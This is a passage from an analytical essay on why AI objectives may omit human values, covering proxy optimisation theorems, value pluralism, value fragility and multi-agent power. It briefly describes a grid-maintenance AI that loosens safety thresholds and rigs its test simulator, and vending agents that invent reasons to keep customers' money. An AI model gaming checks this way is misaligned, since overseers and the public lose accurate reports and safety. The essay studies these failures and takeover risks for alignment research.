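Some of Williams's cases concern how much a value matters. He points out that if keeping promises mattered as much as not harming people, the more than 800,000 American couples who divorce each year would be doing something very serious. Adding items to Ross's list would not settle how much promises matter, because fidelity is already on it. Other cases concern things that hardly anyone has considered. Williams wonders whether each human brain might contain a second, subordinate mind in one hemisphere, whose boredom nobody has ever tried to relieve. This is far-fetched, but it shows how odd an overlooked question might look when somebody first raises it.

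Williams writes for moral realists, who believe that a whole society can be mistaken about right and wrong. Someone who rejects realism can still accept a weaker version of his worry, which is that a society may not yet have noticed something it would care about if it knew more.

### How contracts manage with gaps

Lawyers deal with unforeseen cases all the time. Practically all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not settle what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Parties often leave gaps on purpose, because negotiating every remote possibility would cost more than it was worth. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose model with Simon Zhuang appeared earlier, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield have compared an AI's objective to an incomplete contract.

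Suppose a builder signs a two-page contract to fit a kitchen by June for a fixed price. The contract has no clause about piling the old cupboards in the neighbour's drive. He doesn't, because he knows what neighbours expect and would be embarrassed to ignore it. If he did and a dispute followed, a court could consider what reasonable people would have taken the agreement to include. The contract can be this short because the builder's upbringing and the courts supply most of what it leaves out.

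The comparison is somewhat encouraging because it shows that people can delegate important work without listing everything they care about. But an AI may lack the support that makes this possible. The vending machine agents also had short instructions, and they filled the gaps by inventing reasons to keep customers' money. A language model has read enough about contracts and neighbours to predict fairly well what a court would decide, but the prediction may not change its behaviour. Courts also act mostly after the damage is done, and they depend on being able to make the losing side obey.

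### The specification trap

Spizzirri argues that no fixed specification of values can keep an increasingly capable and autonomous AI aligned, even if its writers forget nothing. He gives three reasons. The first, from David Hume, is that facts about what people choose do not settle what anyone ought to choose. Someone may pick option A out of deep conviction, on a whim or through a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice looks the same. The second is Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, which holds that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct resolution. The third is that an AI that changes the world will create situations that its specification does not fit, as the trusted assistant did with consent. Spizzirri calls the result a trap because the known ways around each problem run into another one.

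Spizzirri argues from pluralism that no utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function gives every outcome a number, which puts all outcomes in order, but no such order exists if some values have no common measure. A designer could instead keep a separate score for each value and discard only the options that another option beats on every score. The AI would still have to choose among the remaining options, and for that it would need weights, an arbitrary way of breaking ties, or a person to decide each case. Spizzirri finds all of these inadequate.

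Suppose an AI moderates a website. It can leave a post up, add a warning or restrict who sees it, and its designers score each option out of ten.

| Option | Freedom of expression | Safety | Cultural sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Add a warning | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Restrict who sees it | 5 | 5 | 9 |

If an AI considers only expression and safety, it can reject restricting the post without assigning any weights, because adding a warning scores better on both values. Leaving the post up beats adding a warning if expression gets more than half the total weight, and loses if it gets less. Pluralists deny that any particular weight is correct. Restricting the post scores highest on cultural sensitivity, so an AI that also considers this value can no longer reject that option automatically. An AI that had all three values but lacked correct weights would be unsure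 which option to choose, but one that lacked cultural sensitivity would confidently reject restricting the post, even though that might be the best option.

Pluralism therefore explains why a designer cannot find the right exchange rates between values, which is the problem with a tradeoff proxy. It gives no reason to think that a list must leave something out, since a designer can write down liberty and equality without ranking them. It is also not obvious that breaking ties arbitrarily would make an AI misaligned. If no weighting is correct, the AI has not chosen wrongly by that standard, whichever of the remaining options it picks. People face such choices too, and Spizzirri accepts that even the flexible system he would prefer has to make them, so pluralism is as much a problem for that system as for a fixed one.

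A better version of his point concerns repeated decisions. A moderator who must choose between expression and safety may decide differently on different days, and other moderators will disagree. An AI that handled millions of posts and always broke ties in favour of safety could remove a whole category of speech from the site, even if each decision was defensible on its own. This is a reason to make an AI spread such losses or consult people. But a designer could put either instruction in a fixed specification, so pluralism alone does not show that every fixed specification fails.

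The claim that the world changes is a stronger argument against a fixed list. The Corwin Amendment, which Williams discusses, shows the risk of making a specification permanent too early. Congress passed it in 1861 to try to prevent a civil war. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject, but the states did not ratify it. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might turn out to be wrong and the amendment would have left the country no lawful way to change course.

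Spizzirri thinks somebody might still invent a fixed specification that avoids all three problems, but he puts the burden on them to show how. He also says that regular updates merely replace a frozen set of values with "a fresher dead snapshot". That may be too dismissive, because an old snapshot need not be dangerous if people can correct the specification faster than the AI can do serious damage with it. He accepts this for current systems, whose developers retrain them often enough to keep the gap tolerable, but he expects more capable systems to exploit the gap faster than developers can close it.

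### Is a good enough list enough?

People raise children, run hospitals and judge court cases without a complete list of human values, and the strongest reply to the pessimists is that an AI may not need one either. A price-monitoring agent with rules against overloading other companies' servers, breaking the law or overspending its budget might do its job safely for years. If it violated a value nobody had written down, the damage would probably be limited, and its owner could add a rule. Spizzirri agrees that a fixed specification is often adequate for a supervised tool with a narrow task.

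An AI with wider powers would need to keep extending its list. It might do this as a considerate guest does, by watching how people react and asking when unsure. This works only if someone notices the gap and can object. The dinner host could complain about the recording because she found out about it and still minded. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a machine that tries to satisfy human desires, where the easiest method is to rewire everyone to want nothing more than to lie quietly on the ground. Nobody would complain afterwards, so the machine would get no sign that it had left anything out.

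Revising a list of values can also make it worse. Williams wants societies to become flexible so they can correct their moral mistakes quickly. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, Linch (2019) outlined Williams's argument approvingly, but added in a 2021 comment that a society might just as easily do new and terrible things in the name of good. Spizzirri admits that if an AI's values keep developing, they could similarly drift away from human values, or somebody could manipulate them. He thinks checking such an AI would be at least as hard as checking one with fixed values.

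Somebody would therefore have to decide which revisions to accept. Großmann discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, rather than with a fixed set of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. Defining a fair process may be easier, because people who disagree about religion can often agree on how to hold a vote. But they still have to decide who can vote, and the Romans, for example, excluded slaves.

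## What does a strong optimiser do to the things its objective leaves out?

If any list of human values is likely to leave something out, an AI's objective probably will too. How much this matters depends on what the AI does to the omitted thing while pursuing everything else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when optimising an incomplete objective is certain to make people worse off in the end, and how people might prevent it.

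### The model

In the model, a human wants to improve the world but has to work through a robot. In Neth's version, the state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes. True utility rises whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same.

Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. A cost function *C* gives each state *s* a cost that rises with each attribute, and only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

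The human gives the robot a subset proxy, which includes only *J* of the attributes and leaves the others "unmentioned". The robot then changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the route the robot takes, so their results apply to any optimisation method strong enough to maximise the proxy.

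### Why the unmentioned attributes fall

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound. Suppose the objective includes happiness but not beauty, and some beauty above the minimum remains in the final state. The robot could reduce beauty slightly, which would free the resources used to maintain it without changing the robot's score, because the objective doesn't include beauty. The robot could then use those resources to increase happiness and get a higher score, so it would not have stopped at the original state.

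This makes Russell's remark about extreme values precise. Something the objective leaves out may still survive if it doesn't compete for resources, or if the optimiser is too weak to find the last few improvements.

The proof requires the proxy to rise with each attribute it includes, but doesn't require true utility to do the same. As Neth points out, the theorem therefore also covers measures used only because they correlate with what people want. Step count, for example, is a reasonable proxy for health because people who walk more tend to be healthier. But an AI that maximised step count would take time from sleep and meals for more walking, and a higher count would no longer indicate better health.

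Driving an attribute to its minimum is not always bad. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes, *x* and *y*, can add up to at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Each unit that the AI moves from *x* to *y* raises true utility by one point, so people would want it to reduce *x* to its minimum. Theorem 1 alone therefore does not show that optimising a proxy does harm.

### A website that recommends posts

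Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a website that chooses what to show its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, and the other two are in between. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

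Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts by showing posts in chronological order, which produces little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and wellbeing. The optimiser could then take the following route, using all the available resources at each step.

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
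| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility climbs to 20 and then falls below its starting level. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only one-seventh as much, so the trade is worthwhile. When all four attributes equal 5, the gain and the loss are the same size. When revenue reaches 7 and diversity falls to 1, the loss is seven times as large as the gain, but the optimiser still makes the trade because its score doesn't include diversity.

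Much of the loss in true utility comes between the last two rows, where it falls by about 1.86 points while the proxy rises by about 0.14. Anyone watching only the proxy would think the site had hardly changed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes, and true utility eventually fell below its starting level each time. They used invented numbers, but they argue that real recommendation systems that optimise engagement have contributed to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues found similar curves in reinforcement learning with a simplified reward model (a model trained to score an AI's outputs).

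### When the loss has no limit

The website's true utility never falls below 14.1. Even if diversity could go below zero, the optimiser would leave it at zero, because a negative number has a positive square and so would also use up resources. Other worlds have no such lower limit, and Theorem 2 describes when the loss can be arbitrarily large.

It uses a condition called compactness. For every level of true utility *u*, the condition applies to the set of states that are possible with the available resources and at least as good as *u*, ignoring the lower bounds for now. Compactness means, roughly, that changing the world in one direction for long enough always leads out of this set, because the world either needs more resources than are available or becomes worse than *u*. Neth's example with *x* + 2*y* fails this condition, since one could exchange *x* for *y* indefinitely and things would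 only get better.

If compactness holds for every *u*, no subset proxy is safe in general. For any level of true utility, however low, the optimiser will end up at or below that level if the lower bound of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. If compactness does not hold, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy and one route.

In Neth's simpler example, true utility is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty, and a state is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The AI's proxy objective is happiness alone. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the AI reduces it to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the AI lowers it to −10, which raises happiness only to about 4.32 and reduces true utility to about −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, happiness is still about 4.32, but true utility falls to about −95.7.

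The general proof is similar. Among the possible states with true utility of at least *u*, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. If beauty is above its lower bound in that state, the AI can still trade a little of it for a little more happiness. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with true utility of at least *u*, so an AI that maximises the proxy must end up in a state with true utility below *u*.

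Compactness is plausible when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain that each extra unit of something may be worth less than the one before, or may take more resources to produce. A tenth sandwich is worth less to a hungry person than the first, and a city that keeps adding housing has to build on land that is harder to use. Trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become bad ones.

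### Does the world have a safe minimum?

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong test. It is too weak because Theorem 2 concerns what would happen if lower bounds were low enough, and they might not be. Suppose again that beauty cannot fall below 0, so the AI always ends with true utility of 4.25. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, leaving people slightly better off, because beauty can fall no further. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether people end up better or worse off.

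The compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that has a minimum. Suppose that no outcome can be worse than 0. Every feasible state is then at least as good as 0, including states with less and less of everything, and this set of states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Someone who believes that nothing could be worse than human extinction has values of this kind, and would hardly be reassured that Theorem 2 does not apply to them. Neth illustrates this by rescaling *x* + *y* so that every value lies between 0 and 1 but the order of outcomes stays the same. The AI ends in the same corner, and people rank that corner the same as before, but compactness no longer holds.

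Neth proposes two conditions that concern the minimum directly. The weaker one, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every best possible state contains more than the minimum of at least one unmentioned attribute. By Theorem 1, the AI's final state contains only the minimum of each, so it cannot be a best state if Minimal Balance holds. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over shared resources, where the best settlement would leave something for at least one of the people absent from the negotiations. In his example, happiness and beauty are both about 3.32 in the best state, so Minimal Balance holds. But people might not mind missing the best possible world if the AI improved on the one they had.

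*Actual Balance* is therefore defined relative to the present. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When it holds, the AI is bound to leave people worse off. For example, it holds if happiness and beauty are both at 3 now, because no state without beauty has a value above 4.25, but it fails if both are at 2.

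Actual Balance is enough to guarantee harm, but harm can also occur without it. The website begins with a true utility of 16. If wellbeing alone fell to zero, the site could still reach about 17.3 by giving equal amounts to the other three attributes, so losing wellbeing alone doesn't meet the condition. The same is true of diversity. But the optimiser removes both, and true utility falls to 14.1. When an objective omits several values, people may be worse off after losing all of them, even if gains elsewhere could have made up for losing any one.

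Whether the real world meets the condition depends on what the objective leaves out. If an AI eliminated conscious experience, most people would consider the result worse than the present, however much there was of everything else. Few people would say the same about losing handwritten letters, but a single omission as serious as conscious experience is enough to meet the condition. Neth argues more generally that the present world is somewhat well-rounded, with some reason behind the way things are, so it would be rash to change it radically when we cannot measure everything that matters.

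He also defines two measures of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best possible true utility minus the true utility the AI achieves, which is about 2.4 in the example with happiness and beauty. *Actual proxy loss* is the present true utility minus what the AI achieves. It is 1.75 if both attributes start at 3, and −0.25, a small gain, if they start at 2. If finding and using the true utility function reduced utility by less than 2.4, it would be better than using the proxy, even when the proxy improves on the present.

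All these results describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there. An AI could improve people's lives for years before the losses began, or do harm from its first day. The results also concern objectives that leave something out, although Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that harmful objectives can exist even among tradeoff proxies. They do not show that training is likely to produce such objectives.

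### How much optimisation is too much?

The website would have done very well if its optimiser had stopped halfway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this effect for objectives that may be wrong in any way, not only by omission. It compares a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network with a superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective. The untrained robot is safe because it is incompetent, and would probably fall over and lie on the ground. The superintelligent robot would do everything in its power to reach whatever outcome scored highest, and the world might end up looking nothing like the one we know.

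Their more realistic example is an AI that maintains the software for a power grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and the system shuts down to protect itself, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid now has fewer small outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic one. As with the vending machine agents, the designers could forbid only the tricks they had thought of.

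Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information designers would have to supply for a very capable AI to avoid catastrophe. The amount depends partly on how hard it is to identify a safe outcome and how likely the AI is to be able to bring about any given outcome. If the designers describe one safe outcome in complete detail, it will probably be unattainable, so they have to describe alternatives. For a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

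The proof assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good tells us nothing about whether any other is. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. The researchers extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number of groups would still be enormous. They assume, however, that a group is no easier to attain than a single outcome within it. A large group would usually be easier, because the AI has to reach only one of its members. Designers may therefore need to supply much less information than these figures suggest.

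The same paper contains a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. Even if designers can convey very little about what they want, there is generally some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation pressure that together do better than harmless, uninformed behaviour. In the model, the designers limit the pressure by penalising the AI for departing from that behaviour. Developers do something similar when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training. The right amount of pressure is difficult to choose. The website's optimiser should stop when the proxy reaches 10, but designers can't tell this from the proxy alone.

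### Keeping the other attributes fixed

The optimiser does harm by taking resources from unmentioned attributes, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider what happens if it must keep those attributes unchanged. The designers' objective is the true utility function with the unmentioned attributes fixed at their starting values. If the AI keeps them at those values, any gain in the objective is an equal gain in true utility.

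The AI may have little to gain. The website starts with diversity and wellbeing at 7, which uses 98 of its 100 units of resources. Its current revenue and engagement use the other 2, so the AI could not raise either without lowering diversity or wellbeing. It would do better on a site with spare resources. If diversity and wellbeing started at 5, and revenue and engagement at 1, the AI could raise revenue and engagement to 5 without changing the other two.

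The AI must also be able to avoid changing attributes that nobody has listed for it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognise that this is difficult. Researchers have tried to approximate it by penalising an AI's overall impact on the world.

### Changing the objective along the way

Designers can also revise the proxy as they go. In an extended version of the model, the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. These checks are not enough by themselves, because in the worst case the robot could destroy an enormous amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the next one. The only way to rule this out is to switch the robot off immediately.

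Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning it never reduces an unmentioned attribute more than improving the proxy requires. They also assume it changes the world slowly compared with how often the human checks. Under these conditions, the human can guarantee an improvement by putting the attributes with the highest *sensitivity* into the proxy at each check. Sensitivity is the extra true utility people get from a small additional amount of resources.

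On the website, the sensitivity of an attribute at level *s* is 1/(2*s*), because each extra point is worth 1 and uses about 2*s* units of resources. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and only about 0.07 for diversity and wellbeing, so the designers were right to choose revenue and engagement as the proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the designers should switch the optimiser off. If they don't check until revenue and engagement are at 7 and the others are at 1, they should change the proxy to diversity and wellbeing.

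Combining this with the previous remedy gives a stronger guarantee. At each check, the human puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds everything else fixed. On the website, the robot might first trade diversity for revenue until both were at 5, which raises true utility from 16 to 18. It would then trade wellbeing for engagement in the same way and reach 20, the best possible result. The procedure always converges on a best state if, roughly speaking, each extra unit of an attribute is never more valuable or easier to produce than the one before.

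Neth objects that people who could do all this would hardly need a proxy. To calculate sensitivities, they would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one contributes to true utility. They used a proxy because they could not do that. The objection is even more serious for a value nobody has thought of. The designers in the model cannot fit every attribute into one objective, but they can choose the right ones for the next objective. Designers who had never considered community wellbeing would not know to add it, however often they checked.

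Neth's suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less knowledge. People let the AI maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when life seems to be getting worse overall, and then try to construct a better proxy. They have to notice the decline but don't have to name the value they are losing, and the AI has to let them switch it off. Even then, there is no guarantee of a net improvement, because true utility might fall from the start.

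Noticing the harm may be the hardest part, because the effects of optimisation can be delayed and true utility can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. If the wellbeing of the website's users declined a year after it changed its recommendations, during a recession, its managers would struggle to work out the cause. They might switch off an optimiser that was helping, or blame the recession and keep one that was doing harm.

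## How much value is lost when one component is missing?

If an AI's objective omits one component of human value, people might lose only that component, or everything else might become worthless too. Yudkowsky thinks the latter can easily happen. In *Value is Fragile*, he claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail.

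He later compared human values to a telephone number. Someone who dials nine of his ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to him. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, uses the comparison to argue that an AI with 90% of the right values would not deliver 90% of the value. On this view, a series of 10% improvements is worth little until designers cross a threshold.

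Yudkowsky wrote that omitting just one component of human value could destroy all value, and that this is true of more than one component but not of all of them. He did not give a rule for telling which components these are.

The telephone comparison illustrates the thesis but gives no evidence for it. A nearly correct telephone number is useless because similar numbers belong to unrelated people. A recipe might be a fairer comparison, since leaving out salt only makes bread disappointing, but you can't make bread at all without flour. To know how much value is lost, we need to know which kind of component is missing.

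### Why similar objectives can lead to different futures

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the thesis more generally. If two agents' values still differ slightly after careful reflection, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will tend to be poor by the other's standards.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith sets out the argument for expecting this. Two objectives may agree about nearly all the outcomes people normally encounter, but a strong optimiser searches a much larger range for the highest-scoring outcome, and the objectives may disagree there. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to railway lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. A passenger can take any line from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but the lines separate further on, with one ending in Richmond and another in Warm Springs.

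*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, gives the example of two people, one who values pleasure and one who values people getting what they want. Both would begin by improving people's health. With far more power, the first might turn everyone's life into undifferentiated bliss. The second would object that people in this state had hardly any desires left to satisfy.

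Optimising a proxy can do great damage only if the proxy is badly wrong about some possible outcome. Suppose a proxy scores every possible outcome within ε of its true value. At worst, it overrates the outcome the AI chooses by ε and underrates the best outcome by ε, so the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. If outcomes score up to 100 points and the proxy is never wrong by more than 2, people lose at most 4 points, however strongly the AI optimises.

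An objective with a missing component can be accurate about ordinary outcomes and badly wrong about others. For example, every human life that designers have in mind includes consciousness, so an objective that ignores consciousness could still rank those lives correctly. It would go wrong only when the AI considered replacing people with unconscious machines. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers need to limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can foresee the point at which an objective will go wrong.

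Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight. Across the two essays, he identifies several assumptions that it relies on:

- The AI has a consistent objective about how the world should turn out. If its values contradict each other, or consist largely of rules about its own conduct, it is less clear what pushing them to an extreme would mean.
- The AI optimises very intensely. Some researchers are trying to design powerful systems that don't.
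- The AI keeps wanting more resources. It would behave differently if a small amount gave it 99% of what it wanted.
- The two objectives disagree about the best outcomes. One person may want at least one paperclip and another as many as possible, but a world full of paperclips would satisfy both.
- The AI gives no weight to what others value. An AI that never got bored might still provide variety if it cared about people who did.

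In its simplest form, the argument is that a future optimised for the wrong objective would be no better on average than a random arrangement of matter. Most people would find such a universe worthless, though someone who cared only about preventing suffering might be fairly content with it. This conclusion seems too pessimistic when only one component is missing. An AI with nine of ten components would look for a future with a great deal of all nine, rather than choosing at random. The loss would then depend on how much those nine are worth without the tenth.

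### Does value multiply or add?

The value of the whole may be the product of its components. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) models the value of the future this way, using several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A low score on any factor then lowers the value of the whole, as in these examples with ten factors.

| Scores on the ten factors | Average | Product |
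|---|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The second and third futures have the same average, but the third is worth about a quarter as much because its one fault is so severe. The second row also shows that many modest faults can remove more than half the value, even when no component is missing.

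Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what happens if each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034. A future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures are at least half as good as that. These results depend on the factors being independent. If all five always had the same score, perhaps because good institutions improved them together, about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the one that beats 99.9% of the others.

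The result also depends on the number of factors, which is partly a matter of choice. Ten factors at 0.9 give a product of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Someone who divides freedom into freedom of speech, movement and association would therefore get a lower value for a society that falls slightly short on all three than someone who counts freedom as one factor.

Two components multiply when one is worth nothing without the other, and add when each has value on its own. Beautiful music does not improve a world where nobody can hear it, so beauty and consciousness seem to multiply, at least for people who think beauty needs an audience. An additional friendship is still good in a world without music, so friendship and music seem to add.

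Real values probably combine by both addition and multiplication. For example, the value of a future might be *C* × (*F* + *K* + *B*)/3, where *C* is consciousness, *F* friendship, *K* knowledge and *B* beauty, each between 0 and 1. If all four start at 1, losing beauty reduces the total to two-thirds, but losing consciousness reduces it to zero. This would explain Yudkowsky's claim that some omissions destroy all value and others don't.

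Losing a component can also remove only part of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's wellbeing might be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives, but few people would say the life was worth nothing. A factor like this has a floor above zero. For instance, if losing all variety would halve the value of everything else, the factor for variety would run from 0.5 to 1. Yudkowsky would set that floor close to zero, and people who have happily played Mario Kart thousands of times might set it much higher.

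Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that personal wealth is distributed roughly as we would expect if many factors multiplied to produce it. This is evidence about what makes people rich. We can't learn from it whether friendship is worth having without beauty, because that is a question about values.

### Futures worse than nothing

The product model cannot represent futures of negative value. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign 0 to human extinction, unless a morally valuable successor replaces humanity, and 1 to the best future that people could realistically achieve. If every factor lies between 0 and 1, no future can be worse than extinction. But on many moral views, a future in which billions of beings suffered without relief would be worse than an empty one.

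Allowing negative factors would not solve the problem, because two negative numbers multiply to make a positive one, so a future with widespread misery and no freedom could score well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a future can have negative value. Later in the same essay, they illustrate different moral views by giving the worst feasible future a value of −1 on some views and −10,000 on another.

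An alternative is to count good and bad things separately and subtract the bad. This can make a future's value very sensitive to small amounts of suffering. Suppose there is a limit to how much value good things can add, that one flourishing solar system already reaches half of it, and that bad things subtract as much as the same amount of good things would add. A civilisation could then fill every star system it could reach with good lives and still get no more than half the maximum value if it also contained one solar system's worth of misery. Most people would probably find that too harsh, which is a reason to doubt that value levels off so quickly.

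A missing concern for suffering could therefore be worse than a missing concern for anything good. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the extreme case, in which putting a minus sign in front of the objective, a tiny change to the specification, makes the AI seek the worst possible outcome. An AI that gave suffering no weight would not seek it out, but it would accept any amount as a side effect. If it found a use for vast numbers of simulated workers who could suffer, it would have no reason of its own to treat them well.

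### Are the examples fair?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) objects that Yudkowsky's examples all involve a very particular kind of small difference, in which an entire component is reduced to zero. She argues that they show little about an AI that has every component but gets some slightly wrong, which she thinks is the more likely result of training on large amounts of data.

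Grace compares values to faces. Human faces could be called fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever do. Similarly, someone who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, while a system that learns from examples might not. She also asks what a small but catastrophic difference in values would look like, and doubts that an AI valuing satisfaction slightly more than joy would be a disaster.

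The objection weakens the general thesis that any slight difference is ruinous. But an AI that omitted consciousness would do just as much harm even if such omissions were rare, just as a face drawn without a nose looks wrong even if few people draw one. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to Grace more broadly in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that existing work already addresses her points, or that the points disappear if one states the case for AI risk slightly differently.

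Grace also argues that people's values differ, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse for you, on average, than another person controlling the future. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endless repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine. If a future shaped by such views would have no value, as Yudkowsky's examples imply, then a future controlled by his friends would be as bad as one controlled by an AI that wanted only paperclips. Even people who agree that pleasure is what matters might define it slightly differently and find each other's ideal worlds worthless.

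Despite this, Carlsmith would still trust some other people with the future, because he expects that a great many would do far better with it than a paperclip maximiser. If he is right, some differences in values would not be disastrous even under strong optimisation. This doesn't show the same for missing components, since people who disagree about experience machines still mostly agree that somebody should be conscious.

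### If many agents share power

The fragility thesis is most worrying if one agent takes control and optimises everything. Carlsmith points out that people have never depended on identical values. They live with checks and balances that keep their neighbours from gaining absolute power, so they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do with it.

Grace gives reasons to doubt that a single AI would get so far ahead. She argues that human power comes mainly from shared knowledge and cooperation, so an AI somewhat cleverer than one person should not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, for example, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. But she accepts that many AI systems together could achieve much more than one.

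Sharing power preserves a component only if somebody with power cares about it, or has a reason to supply it to those who do. If ten AIs each controlled a tenth of the world's resources and all ignored consciousness, perhaps because their developers trained them similarly, people would be no better off than with one such AI. If one of the ten valued consciousness, that AI could at least use its own share to protect it, and might bargain with the others for more. Forethought considers this kind of trade and compromise the most likely route to a very good future, though only under the right conditions.

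One of Carlsmith's readers was more optimistic. Population growth adds people who don't share your values, but the reader doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The comparison holds as long as the newcomers have something to gain from you, but Yudkowsky expects AIs to become so powerful that people would have nothing to offer them.

Competition might also remove a component that most agents start with. In a talk about the world after human-level AI, Carlsmith worried that agents who care about beauty or preventing suffering could lose to "locust-like" ones that seek only growth and power. An agent that uses resources for beauty has fewer left for expansion, so even if many agents share power, competition could eventually produce the same loss as a single AI with a faulty objective.

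### How good does the future have to be?

The value lost through an omission also depends on what the result is compared with. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, do almost anything they like without harming others, and have restored the natural world. Many people would consider this close to the best possible future, even if a philosopher could identify something valuable it lacked. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views "easygoing" and argue that few of them are plausible.

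Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure value. If the common-sense utopia has a tenth of the value of the best feasible future, then a 20% chance of that best future and an 80% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed utopia. They admit this is not intuitive. Someone who would refuse the gamble has a reason to think the utopia is worth much more than a tenth.

They still think a near-ideal future is hard to reach on most alternative views. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, and a civilisation could settle 20 billion galaxies, then a perfect one that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If value has an upper limit, a smaller civilisation might come close to it. But the version of this view that makes a near-ideal future easy to reach involves subtracting bad from good before applying the limit.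 A million galaxies of happiness and a million of equal suffering would then cancel out, and adding one happy solar system could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-ideal one.

These arguments support Yudkowsky less than they seem to. A civilisation that stays in one galaxy falls far short of the maximum possible value, but it need not lack any component of human value. Yudkowsky claimed that the future would contain almost nothing of worth, which is a much stronger claim than that it would be worth a small fraction of the best possible future.

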